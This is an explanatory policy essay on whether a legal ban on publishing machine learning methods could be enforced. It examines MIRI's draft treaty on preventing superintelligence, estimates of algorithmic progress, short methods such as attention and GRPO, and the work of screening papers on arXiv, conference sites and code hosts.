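# Enforceability of a Ban on Publishing Machine Learning Methods

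## What a ban would forbid and what counts as enforcing it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People in the field produce models and methods. A model is a finished system, stored as a large file of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A method is a reusable procedure for building, training or running models. Methods include architectures, which specify how a network of simple units passes numbers along; optimizers, which are rules for adjusting the weights after each batch of examples; and training objectives, which are the scores used to tell whether an adjustment is good or bad.

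Model weights and methods differ in size and in what a person can do with them. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, though a handful can then run it. A method may fit on a page. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model at once without understanding it. Using a method also requires code, data and computing power, but a person who has these can build any number of models, including better ones than the inventor's.

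Researchers publish methods mainly through papers, which describe an idea and report tests of it, and through code, which lets other people run it. They also present the same content in lectures and talks. A publication ban legally prohibits sharing specified methods in any of these ways.

### Why anyone proposes a ban

The proposals come from people who fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that building ASI with present techniques would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with notes and precedents.

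Legislators have since taken up the general aim. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. People who violate or circumvent the prohibitions in Sanders's bill would face up to 20 years in prison, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

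The MIRI draft starts with hardware, because AI chips are expensive and come from very few factories. It measures training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility.

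Compute is only one input, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three drivers of frontier progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Analysts usually fold the last two into one number and write

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a laboratory with the same chips can train as though it had twice as many. A cap on training compute does not limit such gains in algorithmic efficiency.

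A dangerous capability that takes an amount E of effective compute takes E/A of physical compute at efficiency A. If A grows by a factor g each year, the physical compute required after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP on the day an agreement begins, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. That requirement has to fall tenfold before anyone can legally train the model with approval, and 1,000-fold before anyone can train it with no oversight. The 1,000-fold fall takes log 1,000 / log g years.

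### How fast methods improve

Nobody knows g well. Most policy writing still uses Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of threefold a year, which is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

Newer estimates range from about 2.5-fold to about 60-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line for each capability level through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute. The median slope was 16-fold a year and a weighted mean was about 60-fold. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold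 to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running models at a fixed benchmark score fell about threefold a year, after excluding the effects of falling hardware prices and competition. The most recent estimate, about 2.5-fold, comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them.

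| Source | What it measures | Rate per year | Years for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly compute to run models | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 7.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running models, net of hardware and competition | 3× | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, including data and later training stages | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.0 |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an existing capability | 16× to 60× | 2.5 to 1.7 |

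The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how little compute a latecomer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Part of that catch-up speed plausibly comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not produce higher ones. Under a halt there would be no stronger model to copy from, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast a world with a cap would reach new capabilities. The rate may be about right for capabilities already demonstrated when the halt begins.

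All of these rates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, which matters because some methods help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Ho's historical estimate implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the changes they tested accounted for less than tenfold of it, and changes they took from the literature for less than tenfold more. In their reconstruction, 88 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from two innovations whose benefit grows with compute. The larger was the switch from an older architecture,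 the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

If that is right, a cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the case for restricting research as well is weaker than the headline rates suggest. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to 10^23, and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI attributes much of recent progress to better data, and notes that capabilities kept rising over a year in which training compute grew little. Research could also change direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term compute constraint, developers might look for algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

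Scher and colleagues base their case for research limits on the average rate of progress and also on the possibility of sudden jumps. Ho estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could come with little warning. An approach outside today's machine learning might need far less compute from the start, and then the thresholds would hardly matter. Barnett, also at MIRI, classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse and expects that a government would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

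The popular version of the argument appears in *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer computers, any measures against superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. On this view, a research ban is needed to keep surveillance confined to data centers.

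### Article VIII and its two versions

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification." It names four categories of restricted research:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required;
- distributed or decentralized training methods that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods optimized to evade the compute thresholds;
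- advances in fabricating AI chips or their components;
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal and even be encouraged as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities." A Research Controls division, inside a new international technical body, would sort restricted research into controlled work and prohibited work. Governments would have to monitor controlled work and open it to the division's review, and stop prohibited work, whoever was doing it. The division could revise the categories as conditions changed.

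The fourth paragraph contains the publication ban. States that join must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the paragraph lists ways of doing so: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues say the list is long because a project can easily be split across borders. A company in one country might hire an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third, and the drafters wanted each government to be responsible for its own part.

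The paragraph is narrower than a general ban on publishing AI research. It binds governments, so a graduate student who posted a forbidden paper would break whatever law her country had passed to comply, and Article IX requires each country to have penalties that deter violations. The paragraph also applies only to prohibited research, so controlled research could apparently still be published after review. Since the first category covers improvements, methods already in textbooks when the agreement took effect seem to remain legal to teach.

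The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a second version of Article VIII. This version has the same list of forbidden acts, the same chip categories and the same split, with "banned" in place of "prohibited," but it defines restricted research much more broadly.

| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Draft on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements with a "significant" effect on capability or a "dramatic" effect on compute | Any improvement to frontier-model methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use |
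| Methods for small hardware | Distributed training that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities; methods optimized to evade the thresholds | Distributed training; methods optimized for widely available or consumer hardware |
| AI outside machine learning | Restricted if it would materially advance toward ASI | Restricted as a category |
| Specific applications | Expressly permitted | No exemption in the article |

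Each wording makes a different part of enforcement hard. Under the wider text, an official only has to decide whether there is an effect, not whether it is dramatic. But that text would cover a lot of ordinary engineering, so officials would have many more people to police. The MIRI text covers less research, but officials would have to judge the size of the effect in every case.

When a reader of the draft asked in an online discussion for a category of prohibited research that could work in practice, one of the drafters replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. MIRI's later papers also leave the scope open. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes no position on which research to prohibit, and Barnett sets the exact scope aside.

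### Three hard cases

Suppose a university group finds an optimizer that trains any neural network with a third less compute. The wider draft plainly restricts it if frontier developers could use it. The MIRI draft probably does not, because a saving of one third is hardly dramatic. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it amounts to about four and a half months of progress. But most algorithmic improvements are about this small. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer and most of the other changes they tested each gave less than a twofold improvement in their small models, yet the improvements combined to a factor of 7.9. A rule that allows each improvement because it is small would therefore also allow the large combined gain. An official could not rely on the group's purpose to decide the case either, since a general optimizer speeds up the training of tumor detectors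 and chatbots alike.

A medical imaging paper with a new architecture raises the opposite difficulty. Its purpose is on the exempt list, so officials must decide whether the architecture advances general capabilities, which nobody may know when the paper is published. The U-Net, an architecture published in 2015 for outlining structures in biomedical images, later became a core component of widely used image generators. One proposed test would ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into another domain. This test targets the right property, but applying it requires an experiment that is itself research into general methods. An official who waits for evidence of transfer will usually get it after the paper has spread.

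Negative results fall outside the categories as written because they improve no method. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found negligible differences among the common learning-rate schedules, which set how large each adjustment to the weights should be as training proceeds. That finding still shows readers where not to spend compute, which would be useful to a competent group racing toward ASI. It is unclear whether it would "materially advance" anything under the article's opening sentence. Experimenters also do not know beforehand whether a result will be negative, so a regulator who judges the plan and a regulator who judges the finished paper could reach opposite verdicts on the same project. Scher concedes, in discussing schemes for registering research plans in advance, that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult.

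In each of these cases, Article VIII leaves the answer to the Research Controls division. A researcher near the boundary could not tell from the article alone whether she may publish, so she would have to ask the division. In practice the ban would work as a licensing system, and people's ability to obey it would depend on how quickly and consistently the division ruled.

### Four standards of success

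People who argue over whether such a ban is enforceable often have different ideas of what enforcement would have to achieve. There are at least four distinct standards, and the later sections judge the ban by each of them.

When critics say that nobody can ban mathematics, they usually mean that no law can erase an idea from everyone's mind. Supporters of a ban do not claim that one could. *Why a research ban?* grants that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks to share results.

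A more modest aim is to keep a method from chosen parties, such as a rival state, a state outside the agreement (a holdout) or a particular company, while others may use it freely. Success is close to all-or-nothing for each method and party, since a single leak is enough to end it. AI companies already pursue this aim when they keep their techniques secret from competitors. Scher considers such secrecy useful but notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

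If the standard is delay, a ban succeeds when a method reaches other people in two years instead of two months, even if all of them eventually get it. The benefit depends on the length of the delay and on g. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, delaying every new method by six months keeps outsiders about a factor of three behind. Scher expects that keeping algorithms and data from spreading would initially slow illicit projects but would not give lasting assurance that they had not advanced.

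The last standard is the total amount of research done, which depends on how many people work on forbidden methods and how much money and equipment they have. A ban can meet this standard by reducing the number of new methods found, without containing any particular idea. Supporters of a ban mostly argue from this standard. *Why a research ban?*, for example, predicts that AI research "would slow down a lot if it were illegal," chiefly because most people and nearly all companies avoid serious crimes.

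In Tadepalli's central calibration, AI becomes about 2.1 times more efficient with each doubling of cumulative research effort, which has lately been doubling about every ten months. If a ban cut the yearly flow of research to a tenth and held it there, the next doubling would take almost twelve years. This calculation is rough, and its individual figures are unreliable. It uses staff growth at AI companies to measure research effort, assumes that the remaining tenth would be as productive per head as the whole, and fails if AI systems take over the research. Even so, it suggests that a ban could fail to stop a good deal of research and still greatly slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

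The standards can also conflict in the opposite way. Complete secrecy inside a few well-funded laboratories would keep methods from everyone else and delay their spread for years, while the laboratories' own researchers kept working at full strength. For someone who fears that those laboratories will build ASI, the ban would succeed by two standards and fail by the one that matters. Someone worried mainly about holdouts and small groups might call the same result a success.

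## Methods short enough to write in a few equations

Critics of a publication ban often argue that some methods are so short that a government would find them hard to contain. People who want to keep methods secret agree that they can be short. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed industrial espionage against AI companies and spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Outsiders cannot inspect those secrets, but they can inspect two very important methods that have been published.

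### The attention formula

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a list of numbers. Older models such as the LSTM processed tokens one after another. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), lets each token draw on many others at once through an operation called attention:

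Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per token. The model computes them by multiplying the tokens' numbers by three tables of weights learned in training. A token's row in Q, its query, works like a search request. Its row in K, its key, works like the label on a file, and its row in V, its value, works like the file's contents.

The ᵀ means that K's rows become columns, so that QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens. The model computes each score by multiplying a query and a key number by number and adding the results, which gives a high total when the two match. The symbol dₖ is the count of numbers in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

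Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores in a useful range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that if the numbers in the queries and keys have a variance of about one, their dot products have a variance of about dₖ. When dₖ is 64, the scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 8. Two scores 8 apart get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, so almost all the weight goes to one position, and training gets very little signal about how to improve. After division by √64, the same two scores are 1 apart and get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

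Most of the formula for scaled dot-product attention was already public in 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* describes the older dot-product attention as identical except for the scaling factor, so only the division by √dₖ was new. The bigger novelty was building the whole model around attention and dropping token-by-token processing, an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

### A reinforcement learning objective

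In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the model toward the answers that beat the group's average. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applied GRPO to a language model for the game of Go, gives the full objective. In slightly simplified notation it is:

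J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ( min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KL ) ]

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J, θ | The objective, and the model's weights, which training adjusts to make J as large as possible |
| E | The average over training questions and over the answers the model writes |
| G, Lᵢ | The number of answers per question, and the number of tokens in answer i |
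| Σᵢ, Σₜ | Sums over the answers in a group and over the tokens in an answer |
| ρᵢₜ | The current model's probability for token t of answer i, divided by the probability from the earlier copy that wrote the answer |
| rᵢ | The score, or reward, of answer i |
| mean(r), std(r) | The average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: how many standard deviations answer i lies above the group's average |
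| min | The smaller of two quantities |
| clip, ε | A function that holds ρᵢₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2 |
| KL, β | A measure of how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and the weight of that penalty |

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two right with a reward of 1 and six wrong with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. Clipping limits each step, because once a token in a right answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

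GRPO is also a small change to an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The two have nearly the same objective, but PPO trains an extra copy of the model to estimate how good an answer ought to be, while GRPO uses the group's average score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means a developer must hold two sets of weights in memory instead of three.

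Some useful methods need no equation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists many examples. One is the prompt "let's think step by step," which can change how a model behaves on a problem. Another is the finding that developers with a fixed compute budget often get better results by training a smaller model on more data.

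### A complete language model in 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has spent years writing ever shorter programs to teach how language models work. His nanoGPT had about 600 lines of Python in January 2023 and relied heavily on a large software library (Willison, 2023). In February 2026 he released microgpt, which needs no outside library. The program had 243 lines at first, and Karpathy cut it to 200 after finding a simpler way to write one component (*The Illustrated MicroGPT*).

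The file in Karpathy's *microgpt* covers the training text, the code that splits it into tokens, the calculation of how each weight affects the error, a network similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, an optimizer, and the loops that train the model and generate text. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency." The program trains a model with 4,192 weights on a laptop in about a minute, and the model then generates plausible human names. During training, its average error falls from 3.3 to 2.37, roughly the difference between guessing among 27 equally likely characters and guessing among 11.

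### The argument from brevity

These examples support an argument against the ban that runs as follows:

1. People can state important methods briefly.
2. Anyone can copy, memorize or reword a brief statement at almost no cost.
3. A reader can recognize the method's value and use it.
4. So nobody can suppress a method once it is known.

The examples show that the first premise holds for some important methods, but not all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a wide range, from a tuning trick that can be explained in a few spoken sentences to a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Longer methods are harder to steal, but they see no strong correlation between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call. This is the judgment of about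 twenty experts, not a measurement, but the formula above is short enough to make it easy to believe.

A short method may also be only a small part of what a developer wants. Most improvements are small on their own, so a company would need many leaks to gain a rival's whole advantage, even if each leak was easy to get.

### What the equations leave out

Karpathy's "just efficiency" includes many of the techniques that make training large models practical. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text. With a million times as many weights and a million times as much text, his program would need about a trillion minutes, or two million years. Commercial developers avoid this with code that runs on thousands of chips at once, stores numbers at lower precision and moves data as little as possible. Many of these techniques are themselves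 methods, and a ban aimed at efficiency would cover new ones.

Single letters in the GRPO objective also stand for long pieces of work. Computing r requires a scoring program, and computing E requires a collection of questions that the program can score. The weights θ usually come from a model already trained at much greater expense. A user must also choose G, ε and β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people often run GRPO with far more answers per question than they use in related methods, which nobody could infer from the formula. Papers also leave out practical skills.

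How much the length of the full recipe protects a method depends on whether the missing parts are already public. For GRPO they mostly are, since several open software libraries implement it and a user can start from a downloadable model. A new method that fits into existing public code can reuse that engineering. For example, someone with a working attention program that lacks the scaling factor could add the factor by editing one line. The length protects a method that needs new infrastructure, such as software written for one particular chip or a large private collection of training tasks, but does little to protect a small change to infrastructure that everyone already has.

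### Rewording and the limits of filters

A method short enough to write in a few equations is easy to copy. Opponents of US export limits on encryption printed the code on shirts and in books, and a researcher can memorize the attention formula. Rewording is a bigger problem for a censor, because people routinely describe the same method in different words without trying to hide anything.

*Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) writes attention as a sum over tokens for one query at a time, while the 2017 paper multiplies whole matrices. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds a term inside the softmax that stops a token from reading later ones. A writer could also describe the method without symbols, as scoring every pair of tokens, shrinking the scores, turning them into weights and using those weights to average the tokens' contents.

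The notation for GRPO varies even more. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* the letter r is a reward. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, r is the probability ratio and the reward is R. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) calls the ratio ρ and leaves out the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* gives a second version in an appendix, for when the current model and the earlier copy are the same. The ratio then equals one and min and clip disappear, so a filter that looked for the clipping step would miss this version. The remaining rule updates the weights to change each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, with a correction toward the reference model.

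Code is just as flexible. A commenter on *Microgpt*, a Hacker News thread started by tambourine_man, rewrote Karpathy's program in the programming language Rust as a learning exercise. The commenter reported that the hardest part was fitting one data structure to Rust's rules. The Rust program uses the same method but shares very little text with the original.

A filter that compares documents with stored passages or patterns can find exact copies of a file. It cannot reliably find a method, because a method has no fixed wording, and looser patterns also match unrelated documents. For example, the formula for Aᵢ is the standard score taught in introductory statistics, so a filter loose enough to find every version of it would also flag a lot of statistics homework.

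So a censor has to judge what a document means. Human experts can do this slowly, and AI systems can now do some of it quickly. Scher proposes that an AI review all the code at high-risk organizations and report, for instance, that a file implements a novel training algorithm. Changing the letters should not fool such a reviewer. But Scher warns that the system would have to resist deliberate tricks, and that outside inspectors would need proof that it had examined the right code.

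Even a perfect reader would need a rule for deciding when two versions are the same method. *PrAg-PO* uses a variant of GRPO that weights every token equally, which it describes as standard in most reinforcement learning libraries. In a group of two answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 900, the original formula gives each answer half the weight, while the variant gives the long answer 90 percent. Researchers call both GRPO. If a law banned GRPO by name, an official would have to decide whether the variant was the banned method, a permitted modification or a new and better method that needed its own ban.

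A public list of forbidden methods would also spread them, because an adequate description of a short method gives readers the method itself. By contrast, a government can put a missile on a control list without explaining how to build one. If the list of methods were secret, researchers would not know what to avoid. This is a good practical reason to define restricted research by its effect, as both versions of Article VIII do, although officials must then predict what that effect will be.

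### Recognizing a valuable method

The third premise is the weakest. A formula is short because the writer and reader already share background knowledge, such as matrix multiplication, probability and the field's conventions. Needing that background is only a modest barrier, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between several million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It is harder to know which formula matters.

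A reader cannot tell from the attention equation alone that it is more useful than the many variations that fail. "Attention Is All You Need" explains the equation's scaling factor only tentatively. It reports that another form of attention beat the unscaled version when dₖ, the dimension of the keys, was large, and it gives oversized scores as the suspected cause. The paper's test results showed readers that the transformer was valuable. Small tests can also mislead, since many ideas stop helping at larger scale.

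A toy example shows how much less work it can take to state a method than to find it. Suppose a training recipe involves 15 design choices with four options each, which gives 4^15, or about a billion, possible recipes. Anyone who knows the best one can pass it on in 15 letters, each A, B, C or D, however hard it was to find. The recipient needs the same list of options to decode the message, and cannot tell from the letters that this recipe is better than the rest. Someone without the message has to search. If the choices do not affect one another, testing the three alternatives for each choice takes only 45 comparisons. If they interact strongly, the search could be enormous. Real research falls somewhere in between.

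A publication ban could therefore achieve some of what its supporters want even when formulas leak. It would remove the published tests, named authors and follow-up papers that help readers pick out the few good ideas. An anonymous post with a new optimizer would look much like many other anonymous posts. This protection is easily lost, though. If an engineer at a leading company tells a friend "we use this one and it works," the friend has both the formula and a reason to believe in it. Outsiders can sometimes learn that a method works from a product that uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the concept of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, is easy to notice from outside, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

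Using the method also takes compute, data and engineering talent, but a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe.

### Public, secret and undiscovered methods

Whether the brevity argument succeeds depends on who knows the method. It succeeds for attention, GRPO and microgpt, which are public and which so many people have saved or learned that no ban could take them out of circulation. This does not count for much against the MIRI draft, which restricts improvements and leaves existing textbooks alone.

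Public methods can even help enforcement. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that permitted medium-scale training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Unlike a list of banned methods, a list of methods that everyone already knows reveals no secrets. As Scher acknowledges, the check works only on chips that inspectors monitor, so someone with a secret data center could invent a method and use it there.

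Other methods are known only inside one company. The brevity argument is strong here, because a single conversation can leak such a method and the recipient can benefit from it for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for making models more helpful. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. But the fact that a method can leak doesn't mean it can't be suppressed. Scher expects that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked, outsiders would be limited to what they could learn from the open-source community, perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would delay outsiders' access to new methods but not prevent it permanently.

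The ban's main target is methods that nobody has found yet. *Why a research ban?* proposes outlawing the publication of "clever new AI algorithms," and says its authors do not know whether one more breakthrough or five would be enough for AI systems to take over the work of building smarter ones. Scher and colleagues argue that much better methods probably exist, since people learn from far less data than current models need. The brevity argument does not directly apply to these undiscovered methods, because a method must be found before anyone can copy, memorize or reword it.

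A researcher might also come across a short, powerful method by accident. The MIRI draft would require each government to set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. But a researcher can report a discovery only if she realizes what she has found. To find out, she would normally run more tests and ask colleagues, and by then she may have done forbidden research and told several people about the method.

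Publication also affects how many new methods people find. DeepSeek made GRPO by changing PPO, which was public, and other researchers then changed GRPO. The 2017 scaling factor fixed a problem in a published form of attention. If a ban kept inventors from publishing steps like these, they could still use their own work, but outsiders could not build on it. How much this would slow discovery depends on how often those outsiders would have found the missing step themselves.

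## Preprint servers, conferences and code repositories

Most machine learning researchers publish through the same few websites. Someone with a new method typically posts a paper on arXiv, submits it to a conference through OpenReview, and puts the code on GitHub. If she has trained a model with the method, she may upload the weights to Hugging Face. Companies also announce methods on their own blogs. A government enforcing a publication ban would probably start with these services, because they are much easier to find than the researchers.

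### How a method becomes public

arXiv is a preprint server, a website that distributes papers before peer review. An author uploads a paper and chooses a subject category. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an existing one, according to Gault (2026); before that, an academic email address was enough. Software and volunteer moderators then check that the paper fits the category and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. Most machine learning papers have appeared within one or two working days.

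*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). arXiv's computer science and machine learning listings, both titled *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), had 10,471 papers and at least 3,460 papers respectively.

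Few people check these papers. arXiv has nearly 30 paid staff, and about 95 volunteers moderate computer science. January's papers came to roughly 110 per volunteer, which would have taken each of them about 18 hours at ten minutes per paper.

The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and recruited more than 20,000 reviewers. ICLR received about 19,500 for its 2026 meeting. OpenReview handles the papers and reviews for all three. ICLR makes every submission public during review. NeurIPS keeps submissions private until it has made its decisions, but it lets authors post them on arXiv in the meantime. Conference reviewers therefore have very little influence over whether a method becomes public, although they have a lot over who gets credit for it.

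GitHub stores code in folders called repositories. Any user can make a linked copy of a public repository, called a fork, with one click. Hugging Face similarly stores model weights and datasets. On both sites, an upload becomes public at once, without human review.

| Service | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | arXiv, Inc., a nonprofit that left Cornell University in July 2026 | US (a Delaware corporation with offices in New York) | Software and volunteer moderators |
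| OpenReview | A nonprofit foundation | US | Depends on the conference |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Separate nonprofits | US, plus the country hosting each meeting | Peer review, for acceptance only |
| GitHub | Microsoft | US | No human review |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, Inc. | US, and France for its Paris office | No human review |
| Company blogs | The company | Wherever the company operates | The company's own staff |

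Every shared service in the table is subject to US law, which gives one government unusual leverage. The US has already used some of this leverage through sanctions, which led GitHub to restrict accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019.

A government could use this leverage to have papers and code screened before release, order hosts to remove them afterwards, or penalize hosts that carry them.

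### Screening before release

arXiv already has the machinery for a permit system. In late 2025 it began to require that authors of computer science review articles and position papers show proof that a journal or conference had accepted them. The Decoder reported that papers without this proof would probably be rejected. A government could make arXiv ask for a research permit in much the same way. This would work for authors who know that their research is restricted and say so. For everyone else, somebody has to read the papers.

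Suppose researchers submit 10,000 papers a month, about the volume of arXiv's computer science section in January 2026, and 5 percent are restricted. Suppose also that a classifier, a program that sorts papers into restricted and permitted, is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It catches 475 of the 500 restricted papers and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,500 permitted papers, which is another 475, so half of the papers it flags are permitted.

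The share of restricted papers, which depends on how broadly the law defines them, makes a big difference. The table uses the same classifier and the same 10,000 papers.

| Share restricted | Caught | Missed | Permitted but flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 25 | 475 | 950 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 150 | 350 | 3,200 | 89% |

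Under a narrow definition like the one in the MIRI draft, the censor's results would be close to the top row, where most flags are false alarms. Under the wider wording on the book's website, they would be closer to the bottom row, where most flags are correct but there are many more papers to handle.

Someone then has to review the 950 flagged papers in the middle row. If two experts spend four hours each on every paper, the work takes 7,600 hours a month, which would occupy about 51 people full-time. They would cost about $10 million a year, at $200,000 each including overheads. arXiv's total expenses in fiscal year 2025 were about $6.7 million, according to Physics Today (2026). A government could easily afford this, but it might find it harder to recruit 51 people who understand current machine learning well enough and are willing to spend their careers suppressing it.

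The experts would also make mistakes. If they were right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of paper, each month they would release about 48 of the restricted papers that the classifier had caught and block about 48 legal ones. With the 25 that the classifier missed, about 73 restricted papers would be released each month, nearly 15 percent of the total. Four hours of reading might not be enough to reach even this accuracy, since the experts would have to predict how much a method improves training at scales nobody has tried.

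A screening office would also need to keep papers secret while it reviewed them. In November 2025, a software flaw in OpenReview exposed the names of anonymous authors and reviewers. A similar flaw in a screening system could release hundreds of restricted papers at once, already separated from the harmless ones.

These figures also assume that authors do not try to avoid detection, but arXiv's experience with AI-generated papers suggests that they would. arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect submissions, and CERN Courier (2026) reports that the number held for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that such tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools evolve and users react to arXiv's measures. Careless AI text is also easier to detect than a restricted method, because a made-up reference shows that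 the author did not check her paper, while a restricted method may look like any other.

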